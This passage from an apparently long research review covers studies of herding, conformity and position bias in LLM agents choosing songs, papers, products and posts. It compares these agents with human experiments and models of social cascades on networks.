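When a list puts popular songs first, a participant who always picks from the top will appear to follow popularity even if they ignore the counts. Hashemi and colleagues checked for this in the independent condition, where titles appeared in random order without counts. If position made no difference, each of the 48 positions would receive about 2.1 percent of the selections. Most models came close to that. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B modestly favored the top of the list, and people in the corresponding Music Lab condition favored it much more strongly.

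The result fits the limited-attention account of people, who probably don't read 48 titles before choosing one. Part of the human herding measured with the sorted list must come from people's preference for titles at the top, so people respond less to the counts alone than the measurement implies. If the agents' position effect stayed small when the list was sorted, the two populations differ more in their response to popularity than the measured gap between them.

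Hashemi and colleagues considered whether showing counts might itself make agents favour early positions. Their data give some evidence against this, because most models' choices were also nearly uniform across positions in the weak-influence condition, where agents saw counts in random order. Sorting may instead have increased divergence because the prompt in that condition also told agents that the titles were in order of recommendations, which may have drawn attention to popularity. A sorted list may also make the most popular songs easier to identify than 48 scattered numbers do. Hashemi and colleagues propose a direct test in which the list puts the least popular songs first. An agent that favours the top would then choose unpopular songs, while an agent that follows counts would choose from the bottom.

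The choices were nearly uniform for a short list of song titles, but other studies, covered in the next section, find strong position effects when agents choose among products or posts.

### Concentration with every option in view

The agents in the song experiment had to pick four titles before reading any lyrics, so counts could still affect which songs they examined. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, removed that step. Each agent received the titles and full abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, in random order, and could choose any number, including none, to read in full. The agents had no personas and no memory of earlier turns, and all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort.

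Ten communities of 100 agents made their choices one agent at a time. In five of them, each agent saw how many earlier members had selected each paper, while agents in the other five did not.

| Outcome | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers selected per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
| Papers selected at least once in any of the five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |
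| Papers that account for 80 percent of selections in a community | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Selections that differ between two communities | 7.3% | 10.6% |

Visible counts cut the number of selections by 17.2 percent and concentrated the remaining selections on fewer papers. All five communities with counts had a higher Gini coefficient than any of the five without. The drop in selections doesn't explain the concentration, because the Gini coefficients stayed the same when Chupilkin randomly discarded selections until every community had an equal number.

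It is less clear why the agents that saw counts chose shorter lists. They also read a short explanation of what the numbers meant, which may have suggested that they should be choosy. The first agent in each community saw only zeros, so any effect on its choices would have to come from the explanation and the display, not from popularity. These first agents selected two fewer papers on average than their counterparts without counts. With only five pairs, the uncertainty interval runs from seven fewer to three more, so the explanation could account for much of the drop or none of it.

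To isolate the effect of popularity, Chupilkin ran a second experiment with randomly assigned head starts. It used 20 papers that between 10 and 70 percent of agents had selected when no counts were shown. In each of ten pairs of communities, ten of the papers began with five selections in one community and zero in the other, and the other ten had the reverse. Later agents selected a paper 60 percent of the time when it had the head start and 14.45 percent of the time when it did not. The papers were the same in both cases, so the difference of about 46 percentage points comes from the initial counts and their later effects.

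The 46-point effect is far larger than the five-point effect of a million signatures on a petition. But the first agent in each community saw ten papers with a count of five and 104 with a count of zero, which may have looked more like a shortlist than ordinary popularity. The 46 points also combine the boosted papers' gains with any losses among their unboosted rivals. The advantage was no smaller for the last five agents in each community than for the first five, but ten agents are too few to tell us much about whether it would eventually fade.

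Early leads showed signs of fading in the longer communities of the first experiment. A paper that was ten percentage points more popular among the first ten agents than its general appeal and the community's habits would predict was about three points more popular than predicted among the next 90. By van de Rijt's criterion, this drop of about two-thirds suggests self-correction. Without counts, almost none of such a lead remained. The overall rankings of papers were also very similar with and without counts (rank correlation 0.953), although this figure pools the five communities and so averages out some of their differences. In this population, popularity mostly strengthened favourites that the agents already shared, whereas many of the non-reasoning populations in the song experiment promoted songs that they would not have favoured independently.

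Concentration can therefore arise even when agents see every alternative. In the model that Hodas and Lerman fitted to Digg, a story gets few votes mainly because it has dropped out of view. Here the harness gave every agent every abstract, in random order so that position would not consistently favour one paper. The remaining effect was the agents' response to the displayed count, which corresponds to Hodas and Lerman's enhancement factor. Longer feeds or larger context windows would not remove this kind of effect.

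A model that receives every abstract may not use them all equally, as the tests of long inputs described earlier showed. At low reasoning effort, the model may have used the counts as a shortcut and drawn less on the abstracts of papers with a count of zero. This would resemble the way people use counts to decide what to sample, but the bottleneck would be inside the model and would not be visible in the feed or the log of its contents. Repeating the experiment at high reasoning effort would be one way to check.

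Popularity can also affect which response agents choose, such as liking or reposting. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran agents on a simulated microblog and told them which kind of engagement was common there. Popularity cues affected how likely agents were to engage, and also tended to push them further towards the kind of response the instructions had described as common. The same popularity count might therefore start a cascade on a platform whose harness presents reposting as normal, but produce only likes on one whose harness presents liking as normal.

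### Capability and herding

Among the 13 models in the song experiment, the more capable ones generally herded less. Hashemi and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other skills. The rank correlation between index score and divergence was −0.85 with the sorted list and −0.55 with counts alone. Between index score and unpredictability relative to each model's baseline, it was −0.73 with the sorted list and −0.72 with counts alone.

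The study can't show whether general capability or reasoning before answering is responsible, because the reasoning models also had much higher capability scores (32.0 on average, compared with 11.4). The pattern has exceptions. Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning and with a score of 24, stayed closer to its baseline than GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model with a score of 19. Reasoning doesn't prevent a model from picking up on popularity, since DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned it in every log.

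Most of these models are well behind those in use at the end of 2026, and the trend suggests that the problem may be disappearing. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model 100 times to fill a blank in a sentence, to find out which words it naturally used and how often. They then gave the model a choice that included two of those words and told it that the other participants had all picked the one it had used less often.

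With ten such participants, the share of answers that matched the group rose by 33 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and by 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the other four models in between. The group had almost no effect when it had picked a word with a very different meaning. The average effect grew as the group increased from one to five participants and barely changed from five to ten. The test covers only ten sentences, and the experimenters made up the participants, so their answers never respond to the model's. But it shows that newer models still follow others when several answers are acceptable, as is usually the case when an agent picks songs, papers or posts.

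*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) similarly found that conformity depends on the task. Six models that could reliably solve the test questions alone gave in to a unanimous group 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for people in Solomon Asch's experiments on judging line lengths. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it. Across all 12 models, those that solved more tasks conformed less, but the relationship was not statistically significant. With so few models, this is weak evidence against the trend in the song experiment.

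A sharper disagreement comes from *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), which reports no connection between capability and conformity in eight models. Groups of 20 agents discussed a policy that 16 of them privately opposed, and between 64 and 94 percent of the opponents' public statements did not oppose it. GPT-4o mini conformed least, although it was among the models that moved furthest from their baselines when choosing songs. The two experiments probably measure different things. YS told the opponents that they wanted to fit in and not be difficult, and counted neutral statements as conforming. When YS removed that instruction and the suggestion that everyone else agreed, conformity fell to between 52 and 92 percent, so the wording was not the only cause. Still, an agent can hide its opinion out of tact without changing it, whereas the count has affected an agent's judgment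 if the agent picks a song because of it.

When a model can work out the answer to a question, reasoning gives it a way to check the crowd's answer. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) point out in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* that, without reasoning, a model facing a unanimous group has only its own first answer and the group's to go on. Instructions can make it favour one or the other, but those that make it resist wrong answers also make it reject correct ones. In tests of 23 models, reasoning improved both resistance to wrong answers and acceptance of right ones on questions whose answers the models could derive, but the trade-off persisted on harder science questions and on tests of factual recall.

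Reasoning may help even less when a task has no correct answer to work out. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), a cue about other people's choices raised one model's chance of selecting a product from about even to nearly certain. This was so close to the maximum that the experiment could not show whether more reasoning made a difference. An agent told to forward fault reports can recognise the charger warning as a fault report however many likes it has, but an agent that has to pick the most interesting of 40 posts has no comparable test, and a warning with no likes is at a disadvantage there.

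## Experiments on feed position and feed length

The effects of a post's position and age can't be separated in the Digg and Twitter records, but an experiment can separate them by shuffling the order. Experiments with people have consistently found that the top of a list gets more attention, while experiments with AI agents have had mixed results. In the song experiment, most models chose about equally from all 48 positions, but in a simulated Twitter feed the first three of 40 posts received 70 percent of the responses.

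### How much position matters to people

In *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, Lerman and Hogg (2014) paid people on Mechanical Turk to look through 100 science stories and recommend the ones they thought important. Each story had a title and a short description, and nobody saw how many recommendations it already had. The software prompted people who tried to finish after fewer than five actions. After they excluded anyone who recommended more than 20 stories, Lerman and Hogg had data from 1,518 people, who recommended about nine stories each.

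Some participants saw the stories in a random order. Lerman and Hogg used these participants' votes to measure each story's appeal, then compared the votes cast at each position with the number expected from appeal alone. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down, and attention rose slightly at the end of the list.

In a follow-up, Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, wrote the chance that a person votes for story s at position p as

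ρ(s, p) = rₛ · vₚ

Here rₛ is the story's appeal, the chance that someone who looks at it votes for it, and vₚ is the visibility of the position. Vote counts determine only the product of the two, so Hogg and Lerman set the visibility of the top position to 1. If 20 percent of people vote for a story at the top, about 4 percent would vote for it in the middle of the list.

The formula assumes that people decide separately whether to look at each story. Other models assume that people read down from the top until they quit. Hogg and Lerman did not see this pattern in people's clicks, although people tended to act on stories close to one another.

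The follow-up also showed vote counts to some participants. After correcting for appeal and position, Hogg and Lerman found that stories with counts in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many votes as those in the bottom quarter. The corresponding ratio was about three for appeal and four for position, so position affected these participants' votes more than the displayed counts did.

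Position can also create hits when people can't see vote counts. When Lerman and Hogg put the most recommended stories first, the order hardly changed after the first 50 or so people, and later votes went mainly to the stories that were already ahead. They ran this condition twice with separate groups. For the most appealing quarter of the stories, the two groups' votes were not significantly correlated. Some of the unpredictability in Music Lab's sorted list may therefore have come from the order of the songs alone.

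Lerman and Hogg also tried moving a story to the top whenever somebody recommended it, much as Twitter did with retweeted links. The correlation between votes and appeal was then 0.77, compared with 0.45 when everyone saw the same fixed order.

People in these experiments worked for pay, but position matters in ordinary use too. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) analysed ten million article recommendations, some in shuffled order, and found a strong relationship between an article's rank and whether users clicked on it.

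### Forty posts in one call

Li and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini agents responded far more unevenly across feed positions. The feed showed the newest posts first, but the researchers had assigned timestamps at random, so a post's position did not depend on its content. Agents in the control group engaged with 85 percent of ordinary posts at position 0, the top of the feed, and only 0.7 percent of those at position 10 or later.

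That is a ratio of about 120 to 1, compared with about 5 to 1 in Lerman and Hogg's experiment. The comparison is rough because the prompt to take at least five actions probably made people look further down the list. Still, these agents concentrated on the top of the feed much more than people did in any of the human data described so far.

Li and colleagues then randomly assigned agents to feeds with extra news posts. They estimated how many times an agent engaged with news in each reading of a 40-post feed.

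| News posts added to the feed | All news actions per step | News reposts per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Two, in random places | 0.227 | 0.037 |
| Four, in random places | 0.363 | 0.064 |
| Two, in random places, under a celebrity's name | 0.347 | 0.100 |
| Two, in the first and third places | 1.618 | 0.141 |

Moving two news posts to the top of the feed raised engagement with news about sevenfold, while doubling the number of news posts raised it by only 60 percent. In the control group, news posts at position 0 drew no more engagement than ordinary posts there, receiving 0.94 actions on average compared with 0.99.

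The displayed time doesn't seem to explain the result either. The software replaced randomly chosen posts with the added ones and didn't sort the feed again, so an added post at the top could have any timestamp. Added posts at the top still received an average of 1.04 actions.

Reposts, shown in the last column of the table, matter most for cascades. Moving the news to the top raised likes from 0.092 to 1.054 per step, but raised reposts only from 0.037 to 0.141. Putting a celebrity's name on the posts, without moving them, had more than half as much effect on reposts. The sevenfold increase therefore overstates how much further a post would spread from the top of these feeds.

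Li and colleagues checked their simulation against a field experiment that increased the share of news in people's YouTube recommendations. The effect per added news item was similar for people and agents. But Li and colleagues found no comparable human experiment on moving news to the top of the feed, and they caution against taking the size of that effect in the simulation literally.

### Shopping agents

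GPT-4o mini was also one of the 13 models in the song experiment, where it only modestly preferred titles at the top. Its results in the two experiments were therefore very different, and in a shopping experiment it tended to have the opposite preference.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues had agents compare two products on separate web pages and add one to a shopping cart. When the products had different ratings and prices, the order of viewing had a significant effect on only four of 17 models. When the ratings were equal, it affected 13, and 12 of these favoured the product they viewed second. GPT-4o Mini was 29 percentage points less likely to choose a product if it viewed that product first, and 50 points less likely when the prices were equal too. Of the 13 models, only GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product it viewed first, which it almost always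 chose.

People who chose between the unmatched products favoured the first by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. There is no human figure for the matched pairs, where order most clearly affected agents.

The preference for the second product may come partly from the harness. After reading the second page, an agent can add that product to the cart immediately, but it has to switch tabs to choose the first. The second page is also the text it has read most recently.

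Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, removed the need to switch pages. Their agents saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one. The researchers shuffled the products and varied their prices, ratings and labels at random, in about 4,000 trials per model. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which product j has a score Uⱼ that adds up the effects of its position and other features. The probability that the agent chooses it is

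e^(Uⱼ) / Σₖ e^(Uₖ)

The estimated position effects give the following probabilities for eight products that differ only in position. Without any position effect, each probability would be 12.5 percent.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
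| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, fourth | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row, but each favoured a different position within it. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top had about the same effect as adding a quarter of a star to its rating. That is a small difference in rating, so content still mattered a lot.

The agents still favoured certain positions when Allouah and colleagues supplied the products as a ranked text list instead of a screenshot. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a platform would have had to measure the effect again after the update.

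If every agent on a platform runs on the same model and sees the feed in the same order, they all favour the same position. With GPT-4.1, the most popular position in the table gets 37 percent of choices. In a population split equally among the three models, no position would get more than about 21 percent, because the models' preferences partly cancel out.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

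| Experiment | What the agent saw | Number of choices | Role | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | 48 titles | Exactly four | A listener with favourite genres | Small in most models |
| Li and colleagues | 40 full posts | Any number | A Twitter user | Very strong, towards the top |
| Allouah and colleagues | Eight products | Exactly one | A shopping assistant | Strong, and different in each model |
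| Cherep and colleagues | Two product pages, one after the other | Exactly one | A shopping agent | Often strong when ratings match, usually towards the second |

A fixed number of choices can't fully explain the effect of position. Agents had a quota in both the song and shopping experiments, yet position had a small effect in one and often a large effect in the others. Li and colleagues' agents had no quota, and they don't seem to have followed a hidden one, because they took about 2.5 actions per step in the control group and 4.0 when news was at the top. These figures are the estimated number of news actions divided by the share of actions that went to news.

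The amount of text is a more plausible cause. Forty posts with authors and counts are much longer than 48 song titles, and Li and colleagues' agents also had up to five earlier feeds in memory. The research on long inputs showed that position can affect what a model uses. But Allouah and colleagues found strong position effects in a text list of only eight products, so these effects don't require long inputs. The earlier feeds also complicate this explanation, because if they came first in the input, the top of the current feed was somewhere in the middle, where models often do worst.

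The memory could also have turned a mild preference for the top posts into a strong one. It included the agent's own earlier actions, so an agent that began by liking the top posts would have seen several examples of itself doing so, and language models tend to continue patterns in their input.

A model playing a Twitter user, as in Li and colleagues' simulation, might reasonably portray someone who doesn't scroll far. But imitation isn't necessary for a position effect, because Allouah and colleagues found one in agents that acted as assistants choosing for a typical shopper. Nor is it sufficient, because the song agents also played people and showed no such effect.

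The personas may matter in a different way. Li and colleagues gave their agents no interests, apart from a university subject for the more educated ones, so an agent playing a 28-year-old man with some college education had no particular reason to prefer one post to another. The song agents had two favourite genres to guide them.

*Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (Wanyan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this idea. GPT-4o-mini agents ranked films on behalf of real users. When the agents had detailed profiles based on each user's history, their performance depended less on the right film's position in the list. This was a ranking task, so it is only indirect evidence about feeds.

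Another possibility is that Li and colleagues' agents worked down the feed and stopped early. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. If it responds to the posts in order, starting with the first, and stops after two or three, the top posts will get the most responses even if the model has processed all 40 equally well.

A simple calculation shows how well this fits. Suppose an agent responds to each post it considers with probability 0.85 and stops after each response with probability s. The chance that it gets as far as position p is then

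(1 − 0.85s)^p

To produce about 2.5 actions per step, s has to be about 0.46, allowing for agents sometimes taking two actions on one post, such as liking it and following its author. The formula then puts 77 percent of responses in the first three positions, fairly close to the 70 percent that Li and colleagues observed. But it puts less than 1 percent at position 10 or later, where the observed share was roughly 10 percent. Early stopping could therefore explain most of the pattern, but some agents must have picked out posts from further down.

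Early stopping can't explain the shopping results, because those agents made only one choice, and Allouah and colleagues asked theirs to assess every product first. In the shopping experiments, position seems to matter most when the options are hard to tell apart. When Cherep and colleagues made the ratings equal, the number of models with a significant order effect rose from four to 13. Song titles may have been easier to tell apart, since agents agreed strongly on their favourites even without seeing counts.

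The conflict could therefore have two sources. An agent that may respond to as many items as it likes can stop before the end of the list, and an agent that has to pick the best of several options is influenced by position mainly when nothing else separates them. The song experiment avoided both effects, because agents had to pick a set number of titles and had clear preferences among them. This is a guess that fits the results, but no experiment has tested it directly.

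### An experiment to separate the causes

A direct test would use one set of 40 posts, with no popularity counts and no memory of earlier feeds. It should include GPT-4o mini, to connect it to the existing results, and several newer models, because none of the experiments above includes the leading models of late 2026.

The researcher would first show the model each post alone, many times, to measure the post's appeal directly, as the rate at which the model responds to it. Hogg and Lerman could only estimate appeal. The researcher would then show the posts in shuffled feeds and divide the response rate at each position by the appeal of the posts shown there to get the position's visibility. With 1,000 feeds, a response rate of 10 percent at one position would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

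The researcher would then repeat the test with one change at a time.

| Change | What it would mean if the preference for the top became much weaker |
|---|---|
| The agent must answer yes or no for every post | The agent had been stopping early |
| The agent must choose exactly four posts | The free number of responses was responsible |
| The feed shows only a short title for each post | The amount of text was responsible |
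| The agent sorts posts for an employer instead of playing a Twitter user | The agent had been imitating human browsing |
| The persona includes detailed interests | The agent had lacked reasons to prefer one post to another |

Combinations of these changes would also be worth testing, because the causes may reinforce each other. For example, a long feed might make agents more likely to stop early. Restoring the agents' memory in one version would show whether they copy their own habits.

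Li and colleagues suggest separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt. One way to do this is to label each post with its position on an imaginary screen and then list the posts in a different order. If the agent is portraying a person who looks at the top of the screen, its responses should depend on the labels. If the position effect comes from how the model reads its input or writes its answer, they should depend on the order of the text.

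Researchers could check this more easily with logs from existing simulations. If agents stop reading early, their responses should appear in the same order as the posts. If they scan the whole feed for the best posts, their first response should often be to a post further down.

The design of a harness should depend on why position affects agents' decisions. If agents stop reading early, a company could require them to decide on every message, including the warning about the faulty charger in fortieth place. If agents use position to break ties, the company could show each agent the messages in a different random order. Each decision would still be biased, but the agents would no longer all favour the same message.

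### What happens when the feed gets longer

All of Li and colleagues' feeds had 40 posts, so their experiments can't show whether agents divide their attention as a feed grows. Peng and colleagues varied feed length in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, which simulated the Chinese microblog Weibo with 558 agents running on a small Qwen model. At each visit, an agent received three posts from accounts it followed and 4, 7, 15 or 30 recommended posts, for a total of about 7, 10, 18 or 33. The agent could like, repost or quote a post, or just read it.

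When agents were not told which response was usual, the odds of a response in the longest feeds were 0.27 times those in the shortest. If these are the odds of responding at all during a visit, agents were far less likely to respond when they had more posts to choose from. If they are the odds of responding to a given post, agents might have made just as many responses but spread them over more posts.

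The statistics that Peng and colleagues report imply that each observation in their regression is a post, although they write that an agent selected a single action each time it became active, which suggests that each observation is a visit. The regression's chi-squared of 141,853 and McFadden R² of 0.496 mean that a model with no predictors would have a deviance of about 286,000. A row with a yes-or-no outcome can add at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, to that total on average, so the data must have at least 206,000 rows. Agents were active in 1 percent of 480 time steps, which gives only about 32,000 visits over the 12 conditions if each condition ran once. Those visits would have included about 550,000 posts.

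With 550,000 rows, the same statistics give a response rate of about 7 percent of posts, within the range of 2 to 27 percent that Peng and colleagues report across their conditions. The highest rate means that agents shown the shortest feeds sometimes responded to more than one post per visit, so the "single action" was probably one action per post.

Taking the unit as a post, the regression gives the following estimates for posts that nobody has yet liked or shared.

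| Posts in the feed | Odds relative to the shortest feed | Chance of a response to each post | Expected responses per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 5.8% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 3.8% | 0.38 |
| 18 | 0.47 | 2.8% | 0.51 |
| 33 | 0.27 | 1.7% | 0.55 |

The feed became almost five times as long, but the expected number of responses rose by only about a third. This looks much like divided attention in people. The chance of a response to each post fell roughly as feed length to the power −0.8, almost the same rate as in Hodas and Lerman's formula for people who follow many accounts. In the data of Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, however, people with quiet feeds showed almost no such decline.

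The similarity to people may be a coincidence, because the agents' decline has at least two other possible explanations. One is the position of posts in the feed. In Li and colleagues' control group, about nine-tenths of responses went to the first ten of the 40 posts. If agents treated those ten exactly as before, cutting the feed to ten would still raise the average response per post about 3.6 times. A longer feed can therefore lower the average by adding posts in positions that get little response.

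The other explanation is the mix of posts. Posts from followed accounts made up 43 percent of the shortest feeds but only 9 percent of the longest. If agents responded to 13 percent of posts from followed accounts and 0.5 percent of recommended posts at every feed length, the average response rate would be 5.9, 4.3, 2.6 and 1.6 percent at the four lengths, close to the estimates in the table. The software also ranked recommended posts by recency and relevance, so the longer feeds probably included less relevant ones.

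To test for divided attention, a researcher could keep one post in the same place and change only the number of other posts, drawing them all from the same pool. If the response to that post fell as their number grew, the other posts would be competing with it. The researcher should add posts above it in one version and below it in another, since an agent that stops reading early would be affected only by those above.

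The effect of feed length changed when Peng and colleagues told agents that reposting was the typical response. Posts without any earlier responses still followed the usual pattern, with an estimated 3.7 percent chance of a response in the shortest feeds (seven posts) and 0.8 percent in the longest (33 posts). But the chance rose faster with popularity in the longest feeds. The two were equal at about 41 percent, and for posts more popular than that, agents with the longest feeds were more likely to respond.

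In this condition, agents seem to have relied more on popularity when they had more to choose from. People may do something similar. *The myopia of crowds*, an analysis of five years of activity on 250 question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network, found that users' choices depended more on the order of the answers when a question had more answers. The data are observational but consistent with people taking shortcuts when comparing every answer would take too long.

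When the agents received no instruction about typical responses, however, popularity had a weaker effect in the longest feeds than in the shortest. The popularity counts built up during the simulation, so an experiment would need to assign them randomly at each feed length to show whether longer feeds make agents follow the crowd more closely.

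## Simulated cascades on networks of agents

In the experiments on songs, papers and products, every agent chose from the same list. On a network, each agent sees only what its own contacts have done, and its decision changes what those contacts see next. Baumann and Starnini simulated this process with 1,000 agents at a time. They also measured how a single agent responds to its contacts and tested whether that measurement predicts how far a post spreads.

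### Measuring how one agent responds

All the agents run on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. They receive one of four single-sentence political posts on one of three kinds of network. Two kinds have random links, one averaging two contacts per agent and the other five. The third grows by adding agents that each link to three existing ones. Most of its agents have three to five contacts, while a few hubs have dozens and occasionally more than 100.

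A randomly chosen fraction of the agents, the seed, starts by sharing the post. Each remaining agent decides whether to share when one of its contacts first shares the post, and decides again each time another contact does. Agents cannot take back a share, and the cascade ends after a round with no new shares.

For each decision, the model receives a prompt describing it as a social media user trying to maximise engagement. The prompt contains only the post, the fact that m of the k peers the agent follows support it, and a yes-or-no question about resharing it. The agent therefore has no information about who shared the post or whether it has just declined the same post.

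Baumann and Starnini estimated the response function f(m, k) by sending this prompt 200 times for each combination of post, m and k and counting the yes answers. The standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points. They covered 147 values of k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post. If the model declined to take a position five times in a row, the software chose yes or no at random with equal probability. A combination for which the model always declined would therefore look like a 50 percent chance of sharing.

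| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 2 contacts has | Chance when 1 of 3 has | Fraction needed for a 50 percent chance, at 20 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 41% | 20% | 0.29 |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 4% | 2% | 0.34 |
| "The police should be defunded." | 69% | 23% | 0.32 |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 100% | 82% | 0.28 |

The content of a post strongly affects whether agents with two or three contacts share it, but has much less effect on agents with 20. The fraction of an agent's contacts who have shared a post isn't enough to predict whether the agent will share it. An agent shares at most 1 percent of the time when two of its ten contacts have shared, but 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts have.

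### From one decision to a cascade

An agent gets a new chance to share each time another contact does. Suppose the chance is 0.1 when one contact has shared, 0.2 when two have and 0.4 when three have. The agent declines all three times with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, so the chance that it has shared by then is 0.568. In general, the chance that an agent has shared by the time m of its contacts have is

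F(m, k) = 1 − ∏ (1 − f(m′, k))

where the product runs over m′ from 1 to m. If f is the same at every step, this is the formula of the independent cascade model. If f jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, it describes a threshold model. The agent in the example is more likely than not to have shared after its third contact, although its chance in a single decision never exceeded 40 percent.

The formula multiplies the probabilities because each query is an independent draw. If an agent remembered declining, it might decline again, and repeated exposure would then have less effect.

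Mean-field theory calculates the size of a cascade from F by using averages instead of tracking individual agents. It first finds q, the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. Such an agent was either in the seed or responded to its other contacts, each of which has shared with probability q. Because q depends on itself, the calculation starts from the seed and repeats until q stops changing.

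In a network where every agent has three contacts and responds as in the example, a seed of 10 percent gives q = 10 percent on the first pass. On the second pass, some agents respond to the seed and q rises to 11.9 percent. It settles at about 12.3 percent. Averaging F over the possible numbers of sharing contacts at this q gives a final cascade of 13.7 percent of the agents, so the post barely spreads beyond its seed.

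Whether a very small seed can grow depends on how agents respond when only one of their contacts has shared the post. The measure is R, calculated as it was earlier for hubs but with measured responses instead of assumed ones. On the sparsest network, R is 0.79 for the post about guns and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. Any seed could grow if R were above 1. At 0.79, a modest seed is large enough to grow because agents with several sharing contacts add to the spread.

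The table shows the smallest seed from which the theory predicts that a post reaches half the network.

| Post | Random links, 2 contacts on average | Random links, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration stopped | not reached with a 30% seed | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Police defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Gun ownership | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

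Even the lowest figure means that 16 agents share the post independently at the start. A post on a real platform usually starts with one author, or a seed of 0.1 percent here. Given the measured responses, none of the four posts would probably reach half of any network from a single random author. The simulation does not limit attention, so cascades among agents can be small even without such a limit, because agents rarely follow the first few sharers.

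Full simulations, with a query to the language model for every decision, closely matched the predictions, although the post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted. Baumann and Starnini point out that this close match is expected, because the agents base their decisions only on the post, m and k, and the measurement covers all three. Testing a prediction that leaves out k is more informative.

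### Why an average response gives the wrong forecast

Measuring one response curve and applying it to every agent would take much less work. Baumann and Starnini tested this approach by averaging their curves over all values of k that occur in a network, so that the chance of sharing depended only on the fraction m/k.

This average counts each number of contacts, k, once, however many agents have it. On the network with hubs, agents with ten or more contacts therefore account for 94 percent of the average, though they make up only 11 percent of the population. For the post about limiting migration, the averaged curve reaches 50 percent when 20 percent of an agent's contacts have shared. Agents with three to five contacts, who make up most of the network, reach 50 percent only when between 37 and 46 percent of their contacts have shared. As a result, the averaged response predicts that a seed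 of 1 percent or less will set off a large cascade for every post, when the seed actually needed is between 4 and 13 percent.

Averaging can also make a forecast too low. When one of an agent's three contacts has shared the post about guns, the agent shares it 82 percent of the time, but the average for the sparsest network at the same fraction is 45 percent. Because many agents in that network have only a few contacts, the averaged forecast fails to predict the large cascade and can be too low by about half the population.

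Weighting each value of k by the number of agents who have it reduces the typical error but doesn't remove it. Errors are largest near a tipping point, because each additional sharer brings in others. If each sharer brings in 0.9 more on average, a small initial error grows tenfold (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10).

Testing an agent in one large group works even less well. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. Every post took over every network from a seed of 0.5 percent when they matched the fraction of contacts, but almost nothing spread when they matched the number. Predicting how a company's agents will pass on messages would therefore require testing them with the numbers of contacts they actually have.

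### Fewer in proportion, more in number

Agents with more contacts become likely to share a post when a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared it, but this is still a larger number of contacts. The figures below are for a 50 percent chance of sharing in a single decision, and the ranges cover the four posts.

| Accounts the agent follows | Fraction needed | Number needed | Number needed if the fraction stayed as it is at 20 |
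|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28–0.34 | about 6 or 7 | about 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 0.18–0.29 | 9–15 | 14–17 |
| 152 | 0.08–0.12 | 12–18 | 43–52 |

An agent with 152 contacts would still need six or seven sharers if agents responded only to the number of sharers, and more than 40 if they responded only to the fraction of contacts who shared. The measured response lies between these two figures, so neither of the usual threshold rules describes these agents.

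Like the agents, people on Twitter became less likely to respond to a given number of shares as they followed more accounts. Six sharing contacts have much less effect on an agent with 152 contacts than on one with 20. But when Hodas and Lerman plotted people's responses against the fraction of followed accounts that had tweeted a link, the curves for light and heavy users nearly coincided, whereas the agents' curves do not. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype in which the fraction of contacts needed to influence someone also appeared not to depend on how many contacts that person had.

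Only the direction of these effects can be compared between people and agents. People who had received a link once retweeted it at most a few percent of the time, while these agents almost always share a post that all their contacts have shared. The human figures also include people who never noticed the link, whereas each agent gets an exact, current count of how many of its contacts support the post.

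### Why this does not test divided attention

In these simulations, an agent's prompt contains one post whether the agent follows two accounts or 152, and only the numbers in the prompt change. The post has no competing posts and no position in a feed, so its visibility is always 1.

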